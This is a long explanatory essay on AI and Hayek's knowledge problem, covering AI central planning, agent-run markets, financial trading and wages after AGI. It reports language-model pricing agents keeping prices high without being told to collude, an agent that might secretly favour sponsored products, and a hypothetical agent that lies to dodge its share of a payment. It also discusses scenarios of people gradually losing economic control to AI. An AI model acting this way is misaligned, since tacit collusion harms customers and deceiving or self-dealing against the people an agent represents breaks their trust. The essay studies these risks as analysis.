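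A planner only has to do better than the alternatives, so it doesn't need an exact solution, which markets don't find either. One common objection is that the calculation is too large. Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, cites an estimate that finding an exact allocation of 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take leading supercomputers about 10.5 quintillion years.

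The economists Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke have a better objection. In Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, first published in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, they argue that prices arise when people compete for scarce things in real exchanges, and aren't facts about the physical world that a computer could collect. *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère, 2026) repeats the point, describing prices as outputs of a process of discovery, which means the knowledge a price contains doesn't exist until people trade.

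This reply is weaker against proposals that keep markets. Tupy and Boettke were answering, among others, the law professor Ted Parson, who imagines an AI called Max that leaves markets in place and adds taxes and subsidies to correct for externalities. Max would have plenty of real prices to work from, unlike a planner that abolished exchange.

Martin Sandbu revived the dispute in the Financial Times in August 2026. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension company APG, summarizes his question as whether AI undermines the strongest argument against central planning. Sandbu thought AI might go beyond collecting prices and predict who wants things, and who can produce them at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise."

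Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, quotes that passage in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a scathing reply on Streetwise Professor. Sandbu had suggested that AI could learn about preferences and technology by gathering prices from vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong objects that if AI makes the allocation decisions, those transactions will never take place, so the planner will lose its source of data.

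Pirrong also discusses electricity, where a kind of central planning already exists. In much of the United States, power producers submit offers, buyers submit bids, and a central program works out which plants should run, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. He compares this to the scheme that Lange and Lerner proposed. The example suggests that a central computer can do much of the calculation, as long as producers and buyers still submit their offers and bids.

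The tin market supports only part of Boettke's claim. A planner who had the canner's, the solder maker's and the toy maker's lists could calculate, without any trading, that any price between 60 and 70 would divide four tonnes correctly, though nobody would have to pay that price and the firms would get their tin whether they wanted it or not. The difficulty is getting the lists, which depend on what each firm can make out of tin and how much people want those products.

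(Alex Tabarrok adds another objection in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*. Firms will use AI too, so more computing power makes the economy harder to plan as well as making planners more capable. He assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the others, which is exactly what people who worry about a single dominant AI doubt.)

### A planner that beat two simulated markets

A recent simulation gives a planner much of the information in those lists. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes a program that generates imaginary economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. ("Polycentric" means having several partly independent decision-making centres.) The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand. It then works out how much to produce, using a table of what each sector needs from the others, and gives priority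 to essential goods.

In one alternative, firms respond to prices that adjust to excess demand over ten periods. The other, called a meta-market, also has more arbitrage (profiting from price differences) and more hedging against risk. The program scores all three systems on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and lower scores are better.

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
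|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner won in all fifteen economies and in five more cases in which a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose.

Fernández Salguero warns that none of this shows planning to be better in reality. Only the planner uses the table of inputs. There are 140 firms for 150 sectors, so at least ten sectors are always empty. In a typical economy 40.7% of sectors have no firm, so nobody in them can respond to a high price. The program fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does. The five further economies largely repeat the patterns of the first ten, and the numbers don't come from any real country. Despite the paper's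 title, the planner is a single algorithm, so the simulation doesn't test planning by several centres.

For Hayek's question, the simulation's most important omission is discovery, which leaves out his hardest cases. Innovation appears only as a penalty in the score, so neither the planner nor the firms can invent a product. The simulated people also have demands before anyone offers them anything, and the planner's only difficulty is imperfect information about those demands.

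### Could AI know what it is possible to produce?

Much of what a producer knows is true whether or not anybody trades. For example, a sensor can detect whether a machine is idle. The knowledge of Hayek's shipper would probably be the easiest for an AI to acquire, because a shipping company can track its empty space automatically.

Pirrong thinks production knowledge changes too fast for an AI trained on past data to keep up, as when a machine breaks or someone finds a better way to use it. That is a good objection to a model that is never updated after training, but a weaker one to a system that reads the factory's instruments every second. Hayek was contrasting people on the spot with an office that relied on statistics, which an AI doesn't have to wait for.

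His point about private knowledge is more serious. Firms already work hard, using accounting systems and pay schemes, to find out what their employees know, and they often fail. Tupy and Boettke add that owners who expect a planner to take their property may hide it or stop investing, so collecting the data makes them less reliable. In one test in Fernández Salguero's program, exaggerating their reports left participants worse off on average. But the test tried only one kind of exaggeration, which its penalties happened to deter, and real managers would look for other kinds.

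The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument in July 2026, in a passage that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Café Hayek. The company said productive knowledge is tacit, fleeting, and held privately by the people who acquired it through their work, so a centralized intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner. This is persuasive as long as people do the work. If AI systems ran the factories, they would acquire the tacit knowledge by doing the work themselves, and no employee could withhold it.

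Nobody knows in advance which new methods will succeed, but an AI could run experiments. The APG column asks who would then decide which ideas to test and which failed ones to try again. In a market, millions of people with different opinions make those decisions and bear the losses. A planner could fund ideas it thought unpromising, but it would need a reason to keep funding people who disagreed with it.

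One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay points out that people who claim AI is good at one kind of task but bad at another have had a poor record over the past ten years. Readers of the essay also argue that complete planning is too strict a test, since society could become far more centralized without it. For production, Hayek's obstacle looks increasingly like a matter of cost and cooperation, and less like a limit that no intelligence could ever overcome.

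### Could AI know what people want before they choose?

Some wants are easy to predict without prices, such as a diabetic's need for insulin next month. It is harder to predict how much leisure someone would give up for more goods and services, which is Pirrong's example. The amount varies from person to person and may change from day to day, and people may not know it themselves until they have to decide.

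Other wants depend on products that don't exist yet. The APG column points out that consumers weren't clamouring for an iPhone in 2006. In the Montreal Economic Institute's *No matter how good AI gets, it won’t beat markets* (2026), Boettke likewise argues that no algorithm could have predicted twenty years ago that there would be a market for social-media influencers.

But a want that doesn't exist yet may still be predictable. Someone who has never tasted a hoppy beer has no opinion of it, and no scan of her brain would find one. A friend who knows her tastes might guess correctly that she'll like it, and an AI that knew her well and knew how a million similar people had reacted to their first glass might guess better. Boettke moves too quickly from the claim that knowledge doesn't exist before people choose to the claim that no planner could anticipate their choices.

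The planner would still have to check its predictions. Asking people is unreliable when their answers have no consequences for them, as Tupy and Boettke point out about simulated markets. The planner could instead let one household in a hundred shop with a real budget, and use their choices to plan for everyone else. This would partly answer Pirrong, because the planner would need only some real transactions. It might work well for bread and shoes, but the shoppers could choose only among the things the planner had decided to make. None of them could start a business, such as a brewery, to test whether people wanted something the planner had overlooked.

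A planner that both predicts wants and supplies goods could also go wrong without detecting it. Suppose it predicts that people will enjoy a certain kind of video and gives them little else to watch. If their tastes adapt to what it supplies, its predictions will come true. Galbraith had a similar worry about advertising, but Hayek's reply to him depended on rival producers, which this planner would not have. To tell whether the planner had served people or changed their tastes, someone would have to see what they chose when they had a real alternative.

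### A planner that knew everything

A planner with perfect predictions might still not use them for people's benefit. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu (2023) gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information to avoid the famine but used that information to extract as much grain as possible. Better data would not have helped the farmers, who had no power to refuse.

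Acemoglu also doubts that an AI could gather all the knowledge, because Hayek was as concerned with creating information as with using it. But he thinks AI raises a deeper problem for Hayek's argument even if nobody tries to plan the economy. Hayek assumed that markets keep knowledge and decisions dispersed, but a few large companies were leading the development of AI, and their business was centralizing information. Much of humanity might end up getting its information from a single model.

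Brynjolfsson and Hitzig fear that such companies would also gain political power through lobbying and control over what people read. *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (Hot Air, 2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's March 2026 warning of "the risk of extreme concentration — both economic and political" on the current path. Acemoglu would keep Hayek's goal of decentralization but use regulation to achieve it, although people have for decades cited Hayek as a reason to reject regulation.

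## Do prices still work when AI agents do the trading?

AI could also change markets without replacing them. People might keep money, property and prices but let AI agents do the searching, haggling and buying. Such markets are the closest so far to a test of premise 5, the claim that superhuman AI will be tied to what people want as closely as producers in a market are.

### Bargains that cost too much to make

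The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle problems such as noise from a bar among themselves if bargaining cost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of finding the people involved and agreeing on terms. In a talk on the work, Horton and colleagues pointed out that many of these costs are labour costs, which AI might cut radically.

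Suppose a bar makes $120 from staying open for an extra hour, and the noise costs each of 40 neighbouring households $5, or $200 in total. If each household pays the bar $4 to close early, the bar gets $160 and everyone gains. But no household will organise the other 39 to gain $1. AI agents could agree on terms in seconds, and Seb Krier, who works on AI policy, has proposed using them for this kind of bargaining on a large scale.

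Even when agents make bargaining easy, people can still let others pay. A household's agent could falsely claim that its owner sleeps through the noise. The other 39 households would still pay $156, the bar would still close early, and the owner would save $4. If eleven agents did this, the remaining payments would total $116, too little for the deal to go through. Somebody would have to make the households contribute or give them a reason to be honest.

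The case is stronger for complicated purchases. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents make new kinds of market possible by making it easier to find out what people want, check who they are and enforce contracts. An auction of thirty radio licences, for example, has far too many bundles for a person to value. An agent that knew its owner's business well couldn't value them all either, but it could value thousands, which might bring the result much closer to the best allocation.

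An agent also has to act in its owner's interest. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is happy with the price her agent found but can't tell whether it was the best offer, or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. The seller may then be responding to choices that aren't hers.

### A program run as an economy

Programmers were using prices to coordinate software long before today's AI agents. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum wrote a program called Hayek, made up of many small pieces of code, each with its own bank balance. The pieces bid for control of a simulated table of blocks, which the program had to stack in a given order. The highest bidder paid the previous holder, moved some blocks, and sold control to the winner of the next auction. The piece that finished the puzzle collected a reward. The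 program deleted pieces that ran out of money and replaced them with altered copies of successful ones.

Suppose finishing a puzzle is worth 10. One piece of code buys control for 1, makes a useful opening move and sells control for 5. The next piece improves the position and sells for 8. The last piece pays 8, finishes the puzzle and collects 10. The first piece gains 4 without observing the finished puzzle, because others will pay for a good position. Similarly, a tin miner earns money from canned soup without knowing anything about soup.

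Baum insisted on two rules. The first, conservation of money, meant that trades could move money between pieces of code but never create it. Otherwise, pieces could get rich by paying each other and never solve anything. The second, property rights, meant that no piece could take control from another without paying. Otherwise, a piece would earn nothing for setting up a good position and lose nothing for wrecking one. Baum reported that the program did much worse when he dropped either rule.

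Of the seven features, Baum's economy had payment, losses, rivals, movable prices and outside enforcement. It had no people with purchasing power. Baum decided what counted as a solved puzzle, so the program shows that prices can coordinate software towards a goal somebody has already specified, but not that they would lead software to a good goal.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a similar auction for modern AI agents. Agents that differ in cost and quality bid for a user's task, and the winner pays its own bid, so agents have a reason to bid less than the task is worth to them. Suppose a task is worth $10 to one agent and $8 to another. If the first bids $5 and the second bids $6, the second wins and $2 of value is lost. In theory such losses can be large, but in simulations they were often much smaller than the worst case. The paper concludes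 that this simple auction can capture most of the available value under conditions that agent markets tend to satisfy.

### Haggling over real snowboards

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a $100 budget and a separate agent that did all the bargaining. Once trading began, employees could not approve or reject anything their agents did.

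The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suggests it had identified his taste but not what he needed.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

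The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If the model had made no difference to them, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

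This was a small trial among friendly colleagues, run by a company that sells both models. The market had competition, flexible prices, real money and organizers who enforced the deals, and everyone started with the same purchasing power, but owners could not refuse the deals their agents made. A veto might have prevented the second snowboard, but it would not have helped the owner of the bike much, because $38 probably seemed reasonable to her. This matters for price feedback because customers who can't tell that their agent is costing them money have no reason to switch to a better one, and its maker has less reason to improve it.

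A writer for Mises Wire objects more broadly that if algorithms with fixed goals do both the buying and the selling, the market stops discovering what anything is worth. A ten-minute interview can't capture wants that people discover only by shopping. But people still see what arrives at their door, and the blog Knowledge Problem points out that they reveal some of what they know only then, when they say "That's not what I meant". So discovery can continue if people can correct their agents and the correction affects what sellers earn. It would be slower than in a shop, where a customer can change her mind while holding the product.

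### Too many offers

Agents also have to choose among sellers. Microsoft built a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. They also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better.

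These agents had rival offers and could refuse any of them, but they used that freedom poorly. Vernon Smith's students did better when only sellers could name prices, because the buyers learned to turn down high offers and wait. If customers' agents nearly always take the first offer, a baker has more reason to spend money on faster replies than on better bread. Microsoft tested 2025 models, and later ones may wait for better offers.

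Messages that take little effort to send can cause trouble even if every agent chooses sensibly. A person who has to telephone plumbers calls two or three. An agent can easily contact every plumber in the city, and if all agents do this, plumbers can't tell which customers are serious. People using matching platforms have had the same problem. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites a 2021 study in which Arnosti and colleagues showed that too many applications destroy value on these platforms and that limiting applications restores it.

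According to Knowledge Problem, Imas and Krishnan found this kind of congestion in simulated markets. When everyone used an AI agent, welfare fell by 88%. The agents did not develop prices on their own, but the market recovered most of the gains once the researchers introduced a price mechanism.

The blog calls this a vindication of Hayek, which is half right. The result supports his view that prices help people coordinate, and it shows what happens when people (or their agents) don't have to pay for what they ask for. But somebody had to design these prices, and Hayek admired prices partly because nobody had designed them.

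Prices can still work when agents make mistakes, because the mistakes can cancel out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives two conditions for this. Each consumer must be too small to affect the price much, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge the value of a loaf by about $1, some too high and some too low. If their mistakes are independent, the average will be off by only about 3 cents. Unlike human shoppers, though, AI agents can all run on the same model. If that model overrates one bakery's bread by 50 cents, the average will be off by 50 cents however many agents there are.

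### Reading a price that doesn't move

Agents that trade shares need to learn from prices as well as respond to them. Plott and Sunder tested whether people could pool their information by trading, and Galanis (2026) later ran a similar test on language models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three agents took turns trading shares that paid £1 if the answer to a question was yes and nothing if it was no. Each agent had part of the information needed to answer the question, and together they had all of it.

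They traded with an automatic market maker, a program that always buys or sells and adjusts the price after each trade. The price of a Yes share was

e^(0.01Y) / (e^(0.01Y) + e^(0.01N))

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding. If the price starts at £0.50, a trader who buys 110 Yes shares pushes it up to £0.75. She pays about £69 and gains £41 if the answer is yes. If she thinks only about the current round, she has the highest expected profit when she moves the price to exactly what she believes the probability to be. So her trade reveals her belief.

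In the easiest version, the answer was yes if sales were strong in at least two of three countries. Suppose they were strong in all three, and each trader knows the result for one country. The first trader knows that country A did well, so she sees a 75% chance that at least one other country did too, and she moves the price to £0.75. If A had done badly, she would have moved it to £0.25. The second trader can therefore tell from the price that A did well. He also knows that B did well, so he moves the price to £1.

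In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if exactly two countries did well, and each trader knew about the two countries that the others were named after but not her own. Suppose again that all three did well, so the right price is zero:

1. Trader A knows that B and C did well. Everything depends on A, so she sets the price at £0.50. If B and C had both done badly, she would have known that the answer was no and set the price at zero. So everyone now knows that at least one of them did well.
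2. Trader B knows that A and C did well. Everything depends on B, so he leaves the price at £0.50. If C had done badly, he would have known from the first trade that B did well, and he could have worked out the answer and moved the price to £1 or zero.
3. Trader C knows that A and B did well. Since the price did not move, she can tell that C did well too. So the answer is no, and the price should be zero.

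The crucial piece of information is that nothing happened in the second step. A trader who looks only at price changes will miss it.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models from several companies. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. In about a fifth of the hardest markets, the final price gave the wrong answer a probability of almost 1. Letting agents post public comments did not help, and they usually wrote much less in public than in their private notes.

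The hardest version is a disguised form of a famous logic puzzle in which people must work out whether their own faces are dirty. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none recognized it in the market.

In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often, but they tended to leave the price near £0.50 instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. That is better for anyone who relies on the price, since an uncertain price does less harm than a wrong one. Even stronger models have come out since, so the limit may have moved again.

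Galanis points out that people aren't much better at this. In an earlier experiment by Kneeland, 44% of people could reason about others three steps deep, and only 22% could go four. So the experiment with AI doesn't show that AI traders would make prices less informative than human traders do.

The market had nearly all the features of the bakery. Agents had to pay for shares, could refuse to trade, and lost money when they were wrong. The price moved after every trade, and the software enforced the rules. But these features are not enough to make a market good at pooling information, because traders, unlike bakery customers, have to work out what others know.

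### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can be too good at making money for their owners. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* notes that experiments that year showed such agents reaching prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) measures how the choice of pricing algorithm affects customers. In its simplest market, customers buy 1,000 units from whichever firm charges least. A unit costs 0.10 to make and is worth 0.36 to a customer, so each sale creates 0.26 of value, which the price divides between the firm and the customer. When simpler learning algorithms set the prices, the average price was 0.124 and customers got 91% of the value. In markets that included UCB, an algorithm that keeps trying options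 it knows little about, the average price was 0.158 and customers got 78%.

In a more realistic market, where firms sell different products and customers buy less as prices rise, high prices also prevent worthwhile sales. The paper compares the results with the value produced when each firm sets its own best price given what the others charge. A perfect cartel, whose firms set prices to maximize their combined profit, would destroy 13.7% of that value. Language-model agents in a set-up like that of Fish and her co-authors destroyed almost as much, 12.9%. In two variants with a fixed grid of prices, the loss was 15%, because the agents charged even more than a cartel would.

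That last result is bad for the firms as well as their customers, so it isn't simply clever collusion. It also shows that having several sellers doesn't guarantee competition. Customers could refuse and prices could move, but the firms had stopped acting as rivals. Two human bakers can also keep prices high, but they usually have to talk to each other, and a court can look for evidence that they did. If two pricing agents reach the same result separately, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

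Trading algorithms can do something similar. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two ways this can happen. In the first, each algorithm avoids trading aggressively as long as the others do, and they all retaliate if the price suggests that one of them has broken the pattern. The second depends on a mistake in learning. An algorithm happens to lose money when it trades aggressively, wrongly learns that doing so is always unprofitable, and stops trying it. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they end up not competing, even though none of them follows anything like a strategy.

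Either way, informed traders use less of their information, so prices reflect less of it. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices must leave out some information to reward people for finding it. Here prices leave out more than that reward requires, and the traders earn extra profit as a result.

### Traders nobody can read

All these experiments assume that people can at least examine what the agents did. The economist Markus Brunnermeier questioned this assumption in August 2026 at the Kansas City Fed's annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026) distinguishes asymmetric information from what he calls asymmetric understanding. A man selling a used car may know that its brakes are bad when the buyer doesn't, but she knows what brakes are and can ask a mechanic. An AI trader might predict her behaviour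 quite well while acting on a picture of the world that nobody could explain to her.

Prices would be harder to interpret if investors didn't know what AI traders were trying to achieve. Suppose shares in a copper mine rise from $50 to $55. If other traders buy only when they expect a profit, an investor can guess that somebody has good news about the mine. If she doesn't know the AI traders' goals, she can't tell whether they have good news or are pushing up the price so that they can sell to people like her. She will also be more reluctant to bet against a price that looks wrong, so wrong prices may last longer.

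The canner could still buy its tin without knowing why the price had changed. But a company deciding whether to spend five years opening a new mine has to judge whether a high price will last. Brunnermeier's argument is therefore more worrying for investment than for everyday purchases.

It also weakens the comparison between markets and superhuman AI. Nobody understands a whole market, but people can usually understand the traders in it, or trust an auditor or analyst who does. If Brunnermeier is right, that would no longer be true of markets full of AI traders, and the long record of human markets would be a weaker guide to how these markets would behave.

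He proposes keeping part of the financial market for human traders only. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, a newsletter article about the paper, explains that this part might be slow and quiet in normal times. If the AI market crashed for no obvious reason, regulators could let essential trading move there. Trading there would also keep people in practice, so they could take over in an emergency.

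One problem is that a quiet market has few buyers, so a rush of frightened sellers might crash it too. Another is deciding who counts as a human trader. Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist who responded to the paper at the meeting, asked whether the contest would be between humans and AI or between humans using AI on both sides. A person who does whatever her chatbot recommends would still pass any test of whether a trader is human.

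Rajan also wondered whether AI would make markets different in kind, since people are already hard to understand. He suggested that the greatest danger might be many AI traders doing the same thing at once, as computerized selling strategies did in the crash of 1987. He tested how alike AI systems are by asking three chatbots to improve "Mary had a little lamb", and got three different poems. This is weak evidence about trading, because systems that write different poems can still make the same trades at the same time.

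The direct evidence about AI traders is mixed. Galanis cites an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced an asset close to its true value, while people in the same kind of market regularly create bubbles. But he also cites work by Saxena and colleagues in which AI traders sometimes produced bubbles. Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers, and Ann Saphir of Reuters reported that he presented his scenario as an unlikely extreme.

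In the meantime, Rajan would rely on familiar safeguards such as collateral, supervision and limits on borrowing. Some of these work even if nobody understands the trader. A bank can demand $20 million in collateral before lending to an AI fund without knowing why the fund wants to buy copper shares. That protects the bank if the fund is wrong, but it doesn't help a mining company work out whether the price of copper means the world needs another mine.

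## Would markets still serve people if AI did most of the work?

An AI that buys copper shares for a pension fund is still spending people's money. But if AI did most of the work, people might have much less of the money, because most people get theirs by working. The market would then lack the seventh feature of the town with two bakeries, which is that people hold the purchasing power. The other six features can't make up for that, because even in a perfectly competitive market, the flour would go to a glue company that could outbid every household.

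Companies now need people both as workers and as customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put pay for labour at about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70%. Wages fund much of that spending.

A baker still needs customers who can afford his bread if a machine can run the ovens for less, but that gives him little reason to keep paying workers. If he pays an extra $100 in wages, perhaps $2 comes back to him in bread sales. Each company gains by replacing its workers, even if all companies suffer when customers run out of money, just as each fish farmer gained by switching off his filter.

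### An economy with fewer human customers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy in this way without any AI rebelling. They think the economy mostly serves people for two reasons. People sometimes steer it deliberately, for example by boycotting a company or going on strike. More importantly, companies depend on people's work and have to pay for it, and people then use their pay to decide what companies make. The process they fear goes roughly like this:

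1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.
2. Companies stop training staff, and people stop studying for jobs that may disappear, so AI gains even more ground.
3. Wages become a smaller share of income, so households become a smaller share of customers.
4. Producers follow the money and make more of what AI-run businesses buy, such as computers.
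5. The companies that profit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods a day. Workers receive $60 and spend it all on food, clothes and other things for themselves. Owners receive $40 and spend $20 on themselves and $20 on data centres. Then AI doubles production to $200, but workers now receive only $10. Owners receive the other $190 and spend $30 on themselves and $160 on data centres. The economy has doubled in size, and every producer has responded correctly to what customers will pay for, but people buy only $40 worth of goods for themselves, compared with $80 before.

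Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Some things might still be very cheap, so a family that struggled to buy food could have almost unlimited entertainment.

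This scenario depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress. The scenario also depends on governments not redistributing much more income than they do now. The claim that companies serve people because they need workers is hard to test, because every modern economy so far has needed workers.

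### Governments that live on oil

The closest evidence comes from countries whose governments get most of their money from oil or minerals. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their argument on these countries in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025. They think powerful organizations look after people because people make them money or can threaten their power. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads. A government funded by oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to port, and a better school is mostly an expense. Economists call the poor results in many such countries the resource curse.

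Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. Companies would earn money from AI systems instead of employees, and governments would tax those companies instead of wages. Neither would then profit from educating people or keeping them healthy, and people without an income would have little power to object. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one from oil, because oil runs out and still needs some people to extract it.

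Oil has not been a "curse" for every state that has it. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better still, and its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil.

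So governments that don't need their people's work can neglect them, but some still look after them. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would keep protecting people as it did in Oman, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear. If they are right, people would have to rely on institutions like Norway's, and would need to set them up early. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison because they sell their oil to economies full of human workers and customers, and there is no example yet of a country where those were missing too.

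### Fifty cents an hour

Some economists reply that people would still have jobs even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would. Noah Smith (2024), an economics blogger, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist still hires the secretary because typing would take time away from his deals.

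*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* applies comparative advantage to medicine. Suppose that in an hour, some amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 of care in the same time. The computer should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues more generally that people are short of time and AI is short of computing power, and that these limits differ enough to keep people in work.

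The doctor in this example is safe because computing power is so valuable elsewhere. But suppose it becomes so plentiful that the full amount in the example rents for $2.50. The AI needs only a fifth of that amount to match an hour of her work, so it can do the hour for $0.50, and no clinic will pay her more than that. If she works twelve hours a day, she earns at most $6, and she can't live on that if her daily food and housing cost $10.

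Both sides still gain from trade. If she accepts $0.45 an hour, the clinic saves five cents and she earns something instead of nothing. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not what the job pays. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* wrote that comparative advantage "alone doesn't mean you get to eat", and pointed out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, though they too have a comparative advantage in something.

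Noah Smith answers that computing power won't become that cheap. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more uses for AI, so there is always something valuable for the next computer to do. If he is right, the price of computing power stays high and so does the doctor's pay. Comparative advantage holds at any price, so we can't use it to determine whether he is right.

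### Wages as computing power grows

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to this price in a mathematical model. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that people know how to do all economically valuable work with computers, and that computing power then grows without limit. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

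He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and any bottleneck work that only people did would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't leave any kind of bottleneck work entirely to people.

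If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before AGI, a new computer usually makes workers more valuable, because somebody has to use it. In this formula, a new computer just adds its own output to theirs. Each worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her.

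Suppose A is $1 and H is 100, so workers earn $100 between them. If Q is also 100, they receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they still earn $100, but that is now 1% of the total. As Q keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero.

This supports Noah Smith's claim that pay wouldn't fall to nothing, since the price of computing power settles at A and stays there. It doesn't support his hope that pay would keep up with the economy. (Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does science. Better technology then makes each unit of computing power more productive, and his equations imply that wages rise too, but more slowly than output.)

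Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people used to. Their output would be worth their old wages. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so they can't have been earning less.

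The proof is about total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. In one version of the transition, progress depends mainly on new algorithms, and pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that needed it. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the people in the zone need another scarce resource, such as farmland, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

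Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for the research organization Epoch AI, centres his argument on land and energy. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital (factories and machines) and land. If their exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI raises the effective number of workers a hundredfold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also increases a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would offset that fall.

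Barnett expects technology to improve quickly enough at first to keep wages up, and then to approach physical limits while the number of AIs keeps growing. When human wages fell below subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. But AIs that need less energy than a person could keep working for less than a person's food costs. Barnett's personal guess is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His formula doesn't predict how fast technology will improve.

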